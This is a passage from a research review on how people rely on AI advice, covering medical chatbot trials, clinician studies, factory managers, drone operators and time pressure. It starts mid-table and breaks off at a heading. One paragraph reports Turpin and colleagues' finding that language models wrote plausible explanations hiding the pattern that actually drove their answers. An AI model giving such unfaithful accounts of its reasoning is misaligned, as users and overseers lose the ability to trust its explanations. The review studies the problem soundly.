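| The participant's final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition to the participant. At least another 34 points were lost between the model's replies and the final answer. At most about half of the participants who were offered a relevant condition used it, assuming every successful participant took the condition from the model. Any mention counted, though, so the model may have named the condition only in passing or as unlikely.

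To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. Seven of these 16 participants added symptoms later, either unprompted or in answer to the model's questions. In a conversation about gallstones, the participant never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that might have pointed to the diagnosis.

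Leaving out one detail could change GPT-4o's advice. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain, but only the first mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o's advice to the first was to seek emergency care, and its advice to the second was to lie down in a dark room. The second participant's message was incomplete, but a doctor would have asked how quickly the headache began, and the other symptoms were enough to justify more caution.

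When the models suggested a relevant condition, they often suggested others too. They suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A list of possibilities suits a doctor, who can rule some of them out, but a patient has no good way to recognise the correct answer in it.

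The models' own errors caused some of the losses. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended both an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency number. Bean and colleagues suggest that even occasional mistakes like these could lead people to disregard good advice, much as Dzindolet's students distrusted a reliable aid after seeing it make mistakes.

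### The patient's question and the doctor's questions

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients say and the information a model needs, and cites a classic study of how doctors close it. For 66 of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's own account agreed with the one they finally accepted. Most tests of medical AI skip this questioning because they provide a complete written case.

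A symptom-assessment app can take over some of the questioning by leading the user through a series of questions. In one randomised trial, laypeople's decisions about where to seek care improved from 53 to 65 percent correct with a good app of this type, but their accuracy didn't change with a language model. The two programs also differed in other ways, so the trial doesn't prove that the questions made the difference, but the result fits what Bean and colleagues found in the conversations.

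*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes judging models on this part of the consultation too. Its tests check whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, accounts for uncertainty when advising how urgently to seek care, and leaves a record a clinician can use.

Bean and colleagues also tested such behaviour with simulated patients, which would be convenient for developers, by having GPT-4o play the patient in the same ten scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than people did, and the scenarios in which they did well were different from those in which people did well. One likely reason is that GPT-4o describes symptoms in complete, orderly sentences even when told to act like someone without medical knowledge.

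Exam performance was also a poor guide to how well users did. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, even when fewer than 20 percent of their users succeeded.

### Newer models

All three models in the trial date from 2024, and later ones answer medical questions better. But when given the full scenario, the trial's models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case, so more medical knowledge could add little. A newer model would have to help mainly by asking for missing symptoms and making clear which of its suggestions matters most. Bean and colleagues left open whether better models would improve results with real users or only widen the gap between how models perform alone and how people perform when using them.

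Chat assistants have more room to improve at choosing the next step. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a test in which successive ChatGPT models made 9,900 assessments of how urgently someone needed care. Accuracy rose at first but improved only slightly after GPT-4, and the best model was right 74 percent of the time.

UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests the consumer health product OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product gave 960 responses to cases written by clinicians and recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see someone within 24 to 48 hours.

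How the tester asks the question affects such figures, so a model does not have one fixed failure rate. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly replicated the ChatGPT Health test with five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their combined accuracy was 63.6 percent in a structured, exam-like format and 70.1 percent when the messages read like a patient's. The size of the difference is uncertain because the replication used only 17 scenarios, which a physician wrote with the help of language models.

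None of these tests of newer models included patients or other human users, so they don't show whether Bean's result still holds. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered a trial better suited to that question, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to another listing of the trial, Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, participants used either DeepSeek or a search engine, and the researchers planned to compare them with the model alone and with doctors.

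### Physicians with GPT-4, and the trials that followed

Doctors might lose less because they know which symptoms to report. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, giving 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

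Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The researchers gave GPT-4 a carefully written prompt and each case in full, while the physicians had no training in using it and asked whatever they liked. The comparison therefore combines the effects of the physicians' reluctance to accept good advice and their less effective prompts.

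The trial used GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so it no longer shows what current models can do, but it prompted researchers to try other tasks and ways of working. Goh's group published a second trial in 2025, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care, a kind of problem that often has several defensible answers. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. This time, the physicians using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

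In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues showed some of 70 clinicians the opinion of a customised GPT-4 before they gave their own, and showed it to the others afterwards. The doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy averaged 85 percent with the AI first, 82 percent with the AI second and 75 percent with conventional sources. The difference between the two orders was not significant, so the comparison itself may have mattered more than the order, because it showed doctors where the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs without their having to think to ask.

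In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues reported on AI Consult, a program that advised clinicians without being asked. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, developed it with OpenAI. The program used GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concerns, yellow offered advice that the clinician could ignore, and red required her to read the advice before going on. A busy clinician could therefore see which replies she could leave unread, which a chat window does not show. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the program made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study covered real patients, but OpenAI took part in it, so independent confirmation would be useful.

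Inexperienced users can gain a great deal from a chat assistant even when they have to ask the questions themselves. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. Goh's physicians had less to gain because they already scored 74 percent unaided. Unlike most of Bean's participants, the students also knew medical vocabulary, so they could probably describe a case and recognise a plausible answer.

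### A chatbot and a dashboard for factory managers

The medical trials compared chat with search engines or reference works, which contain different information. An experiment on factory data gave both groups access to the same facts. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries answered questions about machines in a simulated factory. Some used a chatbot built on GPT-4o that could retrieve machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. The others used a dashboard of charts that they could filter and examine in detail.

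The managers did three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the first, they had to find the day with the lowest consumption. The other two required them to combine more measurements and account for conditions in the scenario. After each task, they filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire without the pairwise weighting.

| | Easiest task | Middle task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, chatbot | 93% | 87% | 47% |
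| Accuracy, dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Time, chatbot | 81 seconds | 209 seconds | 380 seconds |
| Time, dashboard | 118 seconds | 181 seconds | 339 seconds |
| Extra workload with the dashboard | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The workload figures are on the statistical model's scale, where zero means no difference. Chatbot users reported less workload in every task, but the gap more than halved between the easiest task and the hardest. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* says in its discussion that the advantage disappeared. That goes further than these estimates support, because even the interval for the hardest task excludes zero.

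Chatbot users were clearly faster only in the easiest task. In the other two they were slower on average, but those differences could be due to chance. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The main analysis suggests that chatbot users were about eight points more accurate in the easiest task, but the difference was not significant in a supplementary test. Neither form was reliably more accurate across the three tasks combined.

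Chat therefore suited questions with short answers, because the manager could ask them without first learning where to find the data on the dashboard. Figliè and colleagues argue that a dashboard helps with the harder tasks because everything stays visible. To compare five machines on four measurements, a manager needs 20 numbers. A dashboard can show them together, but with a chatbot that reports on one machine at a time, she has to scroll back or remember them. Vessey's theory of cognitive fit predicts this kind of extra effort when the form of the information doesn't match the question.

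The experiment only partly supports this account. The chatbot's advantages shrank as the tasks got harder, but the dashboard never became reliably better. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users may have caught up simply by getting used to the screen. The interfaces also differed in more than form, because the chatbot searched and combined data for the manager and so automated more of the analysis. In the hardest tasks, some answers the experimenters counted as wrong may have been reasonable.

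The chatbot may also save less time in a factory than it did in the trial, where the tasks came as written text. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted some of that text into the chat. They finished about 59 seconds sooner on average than those who did not, but were no more accurate. A manager who notices that a machine sounds wrong has no text to paste and, like a patient with a headache, has to work out what to ask.

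Despite the lower workload, managers who used the chatbot were no more willing than dashboard users to act on their tool's answer alone. They were more willing to rely on it once they had checked the result with another analytical tool. These were stated intentions, measured with new, unvalidated questions, but they fit the proposal by Figliè and colleagues to combine the two forms, with a chatbot that answers the question and then opens the supporting chart.

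### Correct advice with a wrong explanation

Chat assistants usually explain their answers, and the explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. Suppose a program correctly tells a walker not to eat a mushroom, but says the reason is its red cap. She is safe that day, but if she concludes from the explanation that brown mushrooms are harmless, she may poison herself later, when she doesn't have the program with her.

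In *Don't Be Fooled* (2024), Philipp Spitzer and colleagues had 160 people make decisions with advice from an AI and later do the task without it. When correct advice had come with incorrect explanations, people picked up faulty reasoning and did worse on their own. The researchers called this damage to people's knowledge of how to do the task a misinformation effect. The incorrect explanations also lowered performance while people still had the AI.

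*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Katelyn Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) had 136 people identify bird species, and varied whether the AI's explanations were correct and how assertively they were worded. Incorrect explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they did with it, and the effect depended on how much they already knew about birds. Someone who knows the species can see that the explanation is wrong and may then reject correct advice, while a beginner is more likely to believe both the explanation and the advice.

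Grading reliance by outcome misses this harm, which appears only when people work alone or have to judge a case that the AI gets wrong. Experimenters have to retest people without the AI to detect it, as Spitzer's group did.

Neither experiment used free conversation with a chatbot, but there is reason to expect the same problem there. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned the pattern. A well-written explanation can therefore leave out what produced the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

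A chat assistant can also give a correct explanation with a wrong recommendation. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation of one asthma case but still advised waiting. A reader who looked only at the recommendation would have missed the one correct and urgent fact in the reply.

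### Length, order and confident wording

Engineers decide in advance how large and how red a warning on a cockpit display should be. In a chat reply, urgent warnings and routine remarks usually appear in the same type, so the reader has to read the text to tell them apart. Bean's participants chose poorly among the suggested conditions, which is consistent with this difficulty, although the trial did not vary the length or layout of the replies.

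In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations that accompanied a model's answers. Participants read each answer with its explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

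Length can therefore hide the part of a correct answer that people need, and it can make a weak answer shown beside the correct one look better supported.

Direct evidence on the order of items within a chat reply is harder to find, but people's use of search engines gives some idea. Bing Pan and colleagues tracked students' eye movements during Google searches, sometimes secretly reversing the order of the results. The students still favoured links near the top, even when those links had less relevant descriptions. If people read chat replies in the same way, a model that lists a common, harmless cause before a rare, dangerous one gives correct information in an unhelpful order. The effect could be smaller in chat, because people may read the whole reply, unlike a page of links.

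Fluent wording is a poor guide to whether the model is right. One of Bean's participants explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that the language models of the time rarely expressed uncertainty unless prompted to. When the models were prompted to express confidence, an average of 47 percent of the answers they marked as confident were wrong. Newer models may do better, but a reader can't tell whether they do from the style of a single reply.

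Wording can also make people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. As with the icing aid's confidence reading, replies have to express doubt mainly when the model is likely to be wrong, because doubt in every reply would make people reject correct answers as well.

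Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, a probability the software can calculate for each answer. People then became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They had little besides the text to go on when the question was difficult, whereas Bartlett and McCarley's participants could judge the coloured dots for themselves and gained nothing from a clearer rating.

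Asking a chat assistant a follow-up question is not an independent check on its answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in GPT-4's replies and recorded how 77 people used them to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Some participants who accepted the errors had first hesitated and asked a follow-up question, then trusted the reply. Those who relied too much also tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole sections of text, while those who relied less read the instructions carefully at the start and edited what they pasted.

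These are correlations, and because the errors were deliberate, the experiment doesn't show how people treat correct replies. But the careful participants' habit of reading the task before the reply would also help when the reply is correct, because people who know what they have to decide can see which part of a long answer is relevant.

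## Uninhabited-vehicle control: what the machine should explain under time pressure

Armed forces want a single operator to supervise several uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, boats or ground vehicles with nobody on board) while software does most of the planning. Someone supervising six drones may have half a minute to accept or reject a plan before the next one arrives, and any explanation of the plan uses up part of that time. Psychologists have tested how much the software should explain.

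### One operator and an automated planner

In the usual laboratory task, the participant sees a map with several vehicles and receives a series of missions, such as searching a harbour for a missing boat. For each mission, an automated planner recommends which vehicle to send. Its advice is right more often than not, but sometimes it fails to account for something, such as a change in the weather. The participant accepts the recommendation or chooses another vehicle. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017) describes this role as being "on the loop" instead of in it. The operator evaluates the software's recommendations, diagnoses any problems and has to know when to reject a wrong decision.

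Researchers score how often people accept right plans separately from how often they reject wrong ones, as they do with lawyers' AI tools. If a new display raises the first rate and lowers the second, people may only have become more willing to accept any plan. If both rates rise, people have become better at telling right plans from wrong ones.

### Plan, reasoning and projection

Transparency is how much of its reasoning, confidence and expected results a machine shows to its user. Many of the experiments use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation. Chen's three levels of transparency cover the three parts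 of Endsley's theory in turn: what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

| Level | What the planner shows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current plan | "Boat 2 goes to the harbour mouth by the northern channel" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "Boat 2 is the nearest with a night camera, and the northern channel avoids the ferries" |
| 3 | The projected outcome, with uncertainty | "Arrives in 12 minutes; the estimate of the current is three hours old" |

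The levels are cumulative, so a display at level 3 normally shows all three rows. The planner does the same work at every level, so these levels are quite different from the ten levels of automation. They specify only what information the planner should give the operator. A designer could present the reasoning for boat 2 as a sentence, a table or a line on the map, and all three would count as level 2.

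Knowing the reasoning behind a plan can help an operator see when to distrust it. Bhaskara describes an example by Joseph Lyons, in which a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who learns that the ground sensors are out of action has a reason to doubt the robot only if she also knows that it relies on them.

### Mercado's experiment

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of vehicles with help from a software agent. For every mission, the agent offered a top recommendation and a second plan. The second plan was better in a minority of missions, so participants had to decide each time whether to accept the agent's first choice. Each participant worked at three levels of transparency: the plan alone, the plan with its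 reasoning, and the plan with its reasoning, projections and uncertainty.

As transparency increased, participants more often accepted the top plan when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Neither their response times nor their workload increased. Mercado and colleagues contrasted this with earlier research, in which transparency had improved performance but also increased response times and workload.

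People could read more without taking longer, probably because the reading replaced other work. Someone who sees two plans without an explanation has to work out why one might be better by comparing distances, speeds and sensors on the map. If the agent lists the considerations it used, she can go straight to them and look for what is missing. This is an inference, because the experiment did not time the reading and the comparing separately.

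The task also made rejection fairly easy, because a participant who distrusted the first plan could take the second, which the agent had already prepared. If there is only one plan, an operator who rejects it has to make her own, and under time pressure that may be a strong reason to accept a plan she has doubts about.

### When more information did not help

Bhaskara reviewed Mercado's experiment and four similar studies. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but the most transparent display was not always the best. Transparency did not seem to affect response time or workload.

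In a study by Julia Wright and colleagues, participants supervised a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. When the agent gave its reasons, participants were less likely to accept a bad suggestion. When the display also showed how old the underlying report was, they became complacent again. The age was correct and relevant, but participants needed to know whether the report was still good enough to act on, and they had no way to judge that from its age. In a second experiment, where participants had more information about their surroundings, seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference to complacency, perhaps because they could already check the route themselves.

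Uncertainty information also had mixed effects. Bhaskara reports that projections and reasoning improved situation awareness in the one study that measured it, but that the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when people saw the uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a similar interface, found that participants performed better when the agent showed uncertainty but appeared to find it less usable, so a designer who relied only on user ratings might have removed information that helped.

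The five studies differed in task, display and wording, so they don't establish that any particular level is best. The results fit the idea that information helps when the operator can connect it to the choice she has to make.

### The cost of checking, and operators with a second task

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and their colleagues in Australia have studied what happens when people must pay to check automated advice. In a 2023 experiment, Loft's group asked people to choose the best vehicle for each mission with help from a planner that could be wrong. Participants could check its advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money. The financial penalty for a mistake was larger on some decisions.

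When more was at stake, participants verified more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but they reported a higher workload. More transparency did not make their decisions more accurate, but participants paid for the calculator less often and no longer took extra time over risky decisions. The explanation therefore partly replaced the calculator, which is a saving with no downside if the advice is right.

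A second experiment from the group, led by Isabella Gegoff, varied the planner's reliability. More transparency led to faster and more accurate decisions and lower workload. When the planner was right 65 percent of the time, transparency kept people from rejecting too much good advice. But people followed wrong advice too readily when the planner was right 90 percent of the time, even with the added information. The planner's good record had apparently given them less reason to read the explanation critically, much as pilots who receive correct commands learn not to check them.

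Neither experiment put participants under much pressure. In 2023, Tatasciore, Vanessa Bowden and Loft added pressure by giving some participants other work to do at the same time, which they had to do without automated help. The extra work made participants feel busier and use the planner's advice more slowly and less accurately. Participants who had only the vehicles to manage used the advice more accurately with the more transparent display. For those with the extra work, greater transparency made decisions faster and raised trust, but it also biased them towards agreeing with the planner.

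Under time pressure, the added information still saved time but no longer had the same benefit for accuracy. The busy participants seem to have accepted plans more readily because an explanation was there, without using it to check them. Agreeing more often does no harm when the planner is right, so an experiment with a perfect planner would have shown only the faster decisions.

In 2024, Tatasciore, Luke Strickland and Loft added a short statement that the planner was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Greater transparency again improved accuracy, speed and workload, but the confidence statement made no overall difference. Participants used the statement to become generally more or less cautious, whereas people in the coloured-dot experiments may simply have ignored the ratings. When the planner was only somewhat confident, participants took longer and rejected more of its advice, both wrong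 and right.

### A countdown for pathologists

Unlike a second task, which competes for attention, a deadline limits how long a person can attend to anything. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested a deadline with 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

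To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues compared the expert's first estimate I, the AI's estimate A and the expert's final estimate F:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

If an expert first answers 40 percent, sees the AI's figure of 60 and then settles on 50, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its figure. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant increase.

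The AI also reduced the effect of the deadline. The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they worked with it, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an error as automation bias when an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong judgement that matched the AI's. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 percent in each condition. But the wrong judgements were further off under time pressure, by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive.

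An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. By that measure, the experts made 38 new errors by following the AI and used it to correct 29 old ones, even though their percentages became more accurate overall. A pathologist deciding whether a sample is fit for sequencing needs to know whether it clears the threshold. An AI that reported a percentage could bring her estimate closer to the true figure and still move it to the wrong side of 25 percent. The display might have served that decision better if it had marked the threshold and shown how uncertain the estimate was near it.

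### Fast and slow advice to drone operators

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment with a much shorter deadline. Seventeen participants watched the view from a flying drone and had about two and a half seconds to classify each object on the ground as a target or not. The AI showed its classification by colouring the sight red or blue. One version of the AI was faster but less accurate than the other.

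When the AI was right, participants classified 87 percent of objects correctly with fast advice and 90 percent with slow advice. When it misled them, these figures fell to 50 and 61 percent. Baker and colleagues attribute the gap to slow advice giving people time to form an impression of the object first, so that a wrong colour conflicted with what they had seen. With fast advice, they tended to comply at once.

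The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the two versions differed in accuracy as well as speed. People usually trust a more accurate aid more and suffer more from its errors. Here the more accurate one did less harm when it was wrong, which suggests that the delay gave some protection. The claim that advice timing "dictates" how teams fail is too strong for a study of 17 people. Baker and colleagues also report results for teams of up to eight, but they simulated those teams by combining individual records, so the millions of simulated decisions don't make the sample any larger.

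In a 2022 luggage-screening experiment, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey separated the effect of when advice is given from the effect of its accuracy more clearly. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter time lowered performance with or without an aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter time lowered performance only for people without an aid. Advice given after an inspection can therefore compensate for a rushed one, but it can't reduce the time the inspection takes, so it is less useful when the machine is meant to save time.

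### The Wharton experiments and the "tripled odds"

*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, a *Stanford Daily* opinion piece about military targeting (Gupta, 2026), reports that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. The figure comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint (Shaw and Nave, 2026). It is correct, but readers could easily mistake it for the answer to a different question.

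Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles that invite an obvious wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the experimenters had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

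The experiment with the time limit had 485 participants. The limit had hardly any effect on how often those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers, which they did 74.6 percent of the time without a limit and 72.3 percent with one. Participants also did not consult the chatbot more often under time pressure.

The tripling appears in a separate analysis that pools the study's three experiments and sorts the same kind of case into three outcomes. Shaw and Nave report each outcome's share with the limit and the approximate change, so the shares without the limit can be estimated from those figures.

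| What people did after consulting a faulty chatbot | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted its wrong answer | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | about 6% | 14% |

The odds of surrender are the first row divided by the second. They rose from 76/18, or about 4, to 80/6.2, or about 13, which is roughly three times as high. The first row barely changed. What fell was the share of people who worked out the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. The statistical estimate is also loose, with a 95 percent interval from 1.03 to 9.88. (The 80 percent is higher than the 72.3 percent in the simpler count, perhaps because the two treat unanswered puzzles differently.)

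Time pressure thus mainly impaired people's own reasoning. That still weakens the human check, because an operator who senses that a plan is wrong can't rescue the mission unless she finds a better one in time. She needs a quicker way to find the right alternative. Telling her to be more sceptical might help if the problem were blind obedience, but it would not help much here.

The time limit also made people less likely to follow the chatbot's correct answers, an effect that gets less attention. They followed 80.3 percent of them without the limit and 67.4 percent with it. This drop is larger than the one for wrong answers, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Typing a question and reading the reply take time, so some people may have run out of time before they could use the answer. Even so, among people with the time limit, frequent chatbot users who got correct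 answers solved 71 percent of the puzzles, compared with 33 percent for people with no chatbot. The frequent users had chosen to consult it, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

In another of the experiments, paying people for right answers and giving them immediate feedback raised their rejection of wrong advice from 20 to 42 percent. Their acceptance of right advice also rose, from 88 to 92 percent, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Immediate feedback is hard to give a drone operator, who may not learn whether a plan was right until hours later, if ever.

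### Why pressure raises reliance in some experiments

Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier results also conflict, since people relied more on automation under time pressure in some experiments and less in others. Differences among the tasks suggest several reasons for the conflict.

One is the effort of getting the advice. The pathologists had the AI's figure in front of them and could rely on it more without spending extra time. The Wharton participants had to open a chat and read an answer, which took seconds away from the puzzle. A deadline leaves less time both for thinking a problem through and for getting slow advice, so reliance should shift towards whichever is quicker.

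The two tasks also require different kinds of answers. A pathologist can move an estimate from 40 to 50 percent, so giving the AI slightly more weight changes the average. Because a puzzle solver either adopts an answer or doesn't, the same small shift may change no answers, especially if about three quarters of people already follow the machine when there is no deadline.

What people know before they see the advice also matters. All the pathologists had already judged the images once, and the more experienced ones relied less on the AI. Someone without a view of her own has no basis for questioning a machine's answer, however much time she has.

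### When an explanation is worth its reading time

The experiments on planners and deadlines point to a simple calculation. Let c be the time an operator needs to check a recommendation by hand, e the time to read the explanation, and r the time for whatever checking is still necessary afterwards. The explanation saves time only if

e + r < c

In other words, reading must take less time than the part of the check that it replaces. If T is the time available and a is the time it takes to give the order, the explanation must also fit:

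e + r + a ≤ T

The following example illustrates the two conditions with invented numbers. A planner recommends one of five vehicles. To check this by hand, the operator compares three facts about each vehicle, such as its distance, fuel and camera, which takes 30 seconds at 2 seconds a fact. A short explanation, "the only one with a night camera and enough fuel to return", takes 6 seconds to read and 8 to verify on the map. A long one, with the planner's full scoring of all five vehicles, takes 24 seconds to read and the same 8 to verify. Giving the order takes 4 seconds.

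| Time available (illustrative) | By hand: 34 seconds | Short explanation: 18 seconds | Long explanation: 36 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Fits | Fits and saves 16 seconds | Fits but wastes 2 seconds |
| 25 seconds | Too slow | Fits | Too slow |
| 15 seconds | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |

The short explanation is most valuable in the middle row, where it lets the operator make a check she otherwise couldn't. With 60 seconds, it is only a convenience. With 15 seconds, she has to accept or reject the plan based on what she already knows about the planner, and any text on the screen distracts her. The long explanation doesn't help at any of these time limits, even though it contains more information.

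The calculation assumes that the operator would otherwise have checked every plan, but she probably wouldn't if the planner is usually right. Suppose she checks 30 plans in 100 by hand, which takes 900 seconds. If the short explanation leads her to read and verify all 100, she spends 1,400 seconds, or 500 more than before. If 10 of the 100 plans are wrong and every check finds the error, she catches all 10 instead of an average of 3, and spends about 71 extra seconds for each additional error caught. Reading the explanations for the 90 correct plans doesn't change any of her decisions.

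That extra time may be well worth spending if a wrong plan could lose an aircraft, but not if a minute's inattention elsewhere could. If the operator reads the explanations but stops verifying them, she spends only 600 seconds and agrees with the planner more often. Her workload falls and her decisions get faster, as they did for Tatasciore's busy participants. Response times alone therefore can't show whether an explanation made checking quicker or persuaded people to stop checking. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to include some wrong plans or record what people look at.

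### Explaining the machine before the mission

When there are only 15 seconds, the explanation has to come earlier. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of introducing people to an automated partner before a surveillance game. Each of the 60 participants flew one aircraft while a software agent flew another. Each pair had four minutes to identify targets on a map and to fly closer to hostile targets to identify their weapons. Flying closer could damage the aircraft, but the agent's could withstand more.

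Twenty participants first read a six-page document on how the agent made decisions and what it did well or badly. Another 20 played a practice round with the agent. The remaining 20 learned only that the agent would help and how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

Average scores were nearly the same, at 1,287 points after the document, 1,295 after the practice round and 1,275 with neither. The groups differed more in their behaviour. Both prepared groups were quicker to send the sturdier aircraft after the weapons, while the unprepared group worked this out over several rounds. Those who had practised used the agent's automatic mode more, and also reported significantly more effort and frustration. Some people in the other groups avoided the mode because they didn't understand it and did not want to experiment once the score counted.

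The document correctly described the agent's strengths, but many readers seem to have taken this description as a complete strategy for the game. They left all the dangerous work to the agent. This reliably earned them about 1,300 points, 600 for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. The best players earned more by taking some risk themselves and finishing early.

In interviews, participants said they valued knowing how the agent chose its targets and where it was stronger than they were. Most found the two formulas behind the agent's priorities too complicated to use while playing. Eight of those who read the document said they needed a round or two before they could apply it.

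Explanations take less time per decision when the operator reads them before her shift, because she reads once and uses the knowledge many times. Ten minutes of reading before a shift with 200 decisions averages 3 seconds per decision, and none of it falls within the 15 seconds when she has to act. But a document can describe only how the planner generally behaves. Facts about the present situation, such as today's estimate of the current being three hours old, still have to appear on the screen in a form she can take in at a glance.

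Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured training and free experimentation, but did not test the combination. Their participants were mostly regular video game players, and their agent followed fixed rules that could be described in six pages. If a system learns, or its maker updates it every few weeks, its rules may no longer match what the operator read.

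## AI options for air battle managers and targeting staff, 2025 and 2026

An air battle manager directs aircraft and supporting forces during an operation. When a missile launcher appears on the map, for example, she decides which aircraft should attack it and what help that aircraft needs. In 2025 the US Air Force held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas in which software teams built AI tools to propose such decisions. The series is called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Mercado's planner offered operators two plans per mission, but some DASH tools produced hundreds.

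### The DASH experiments

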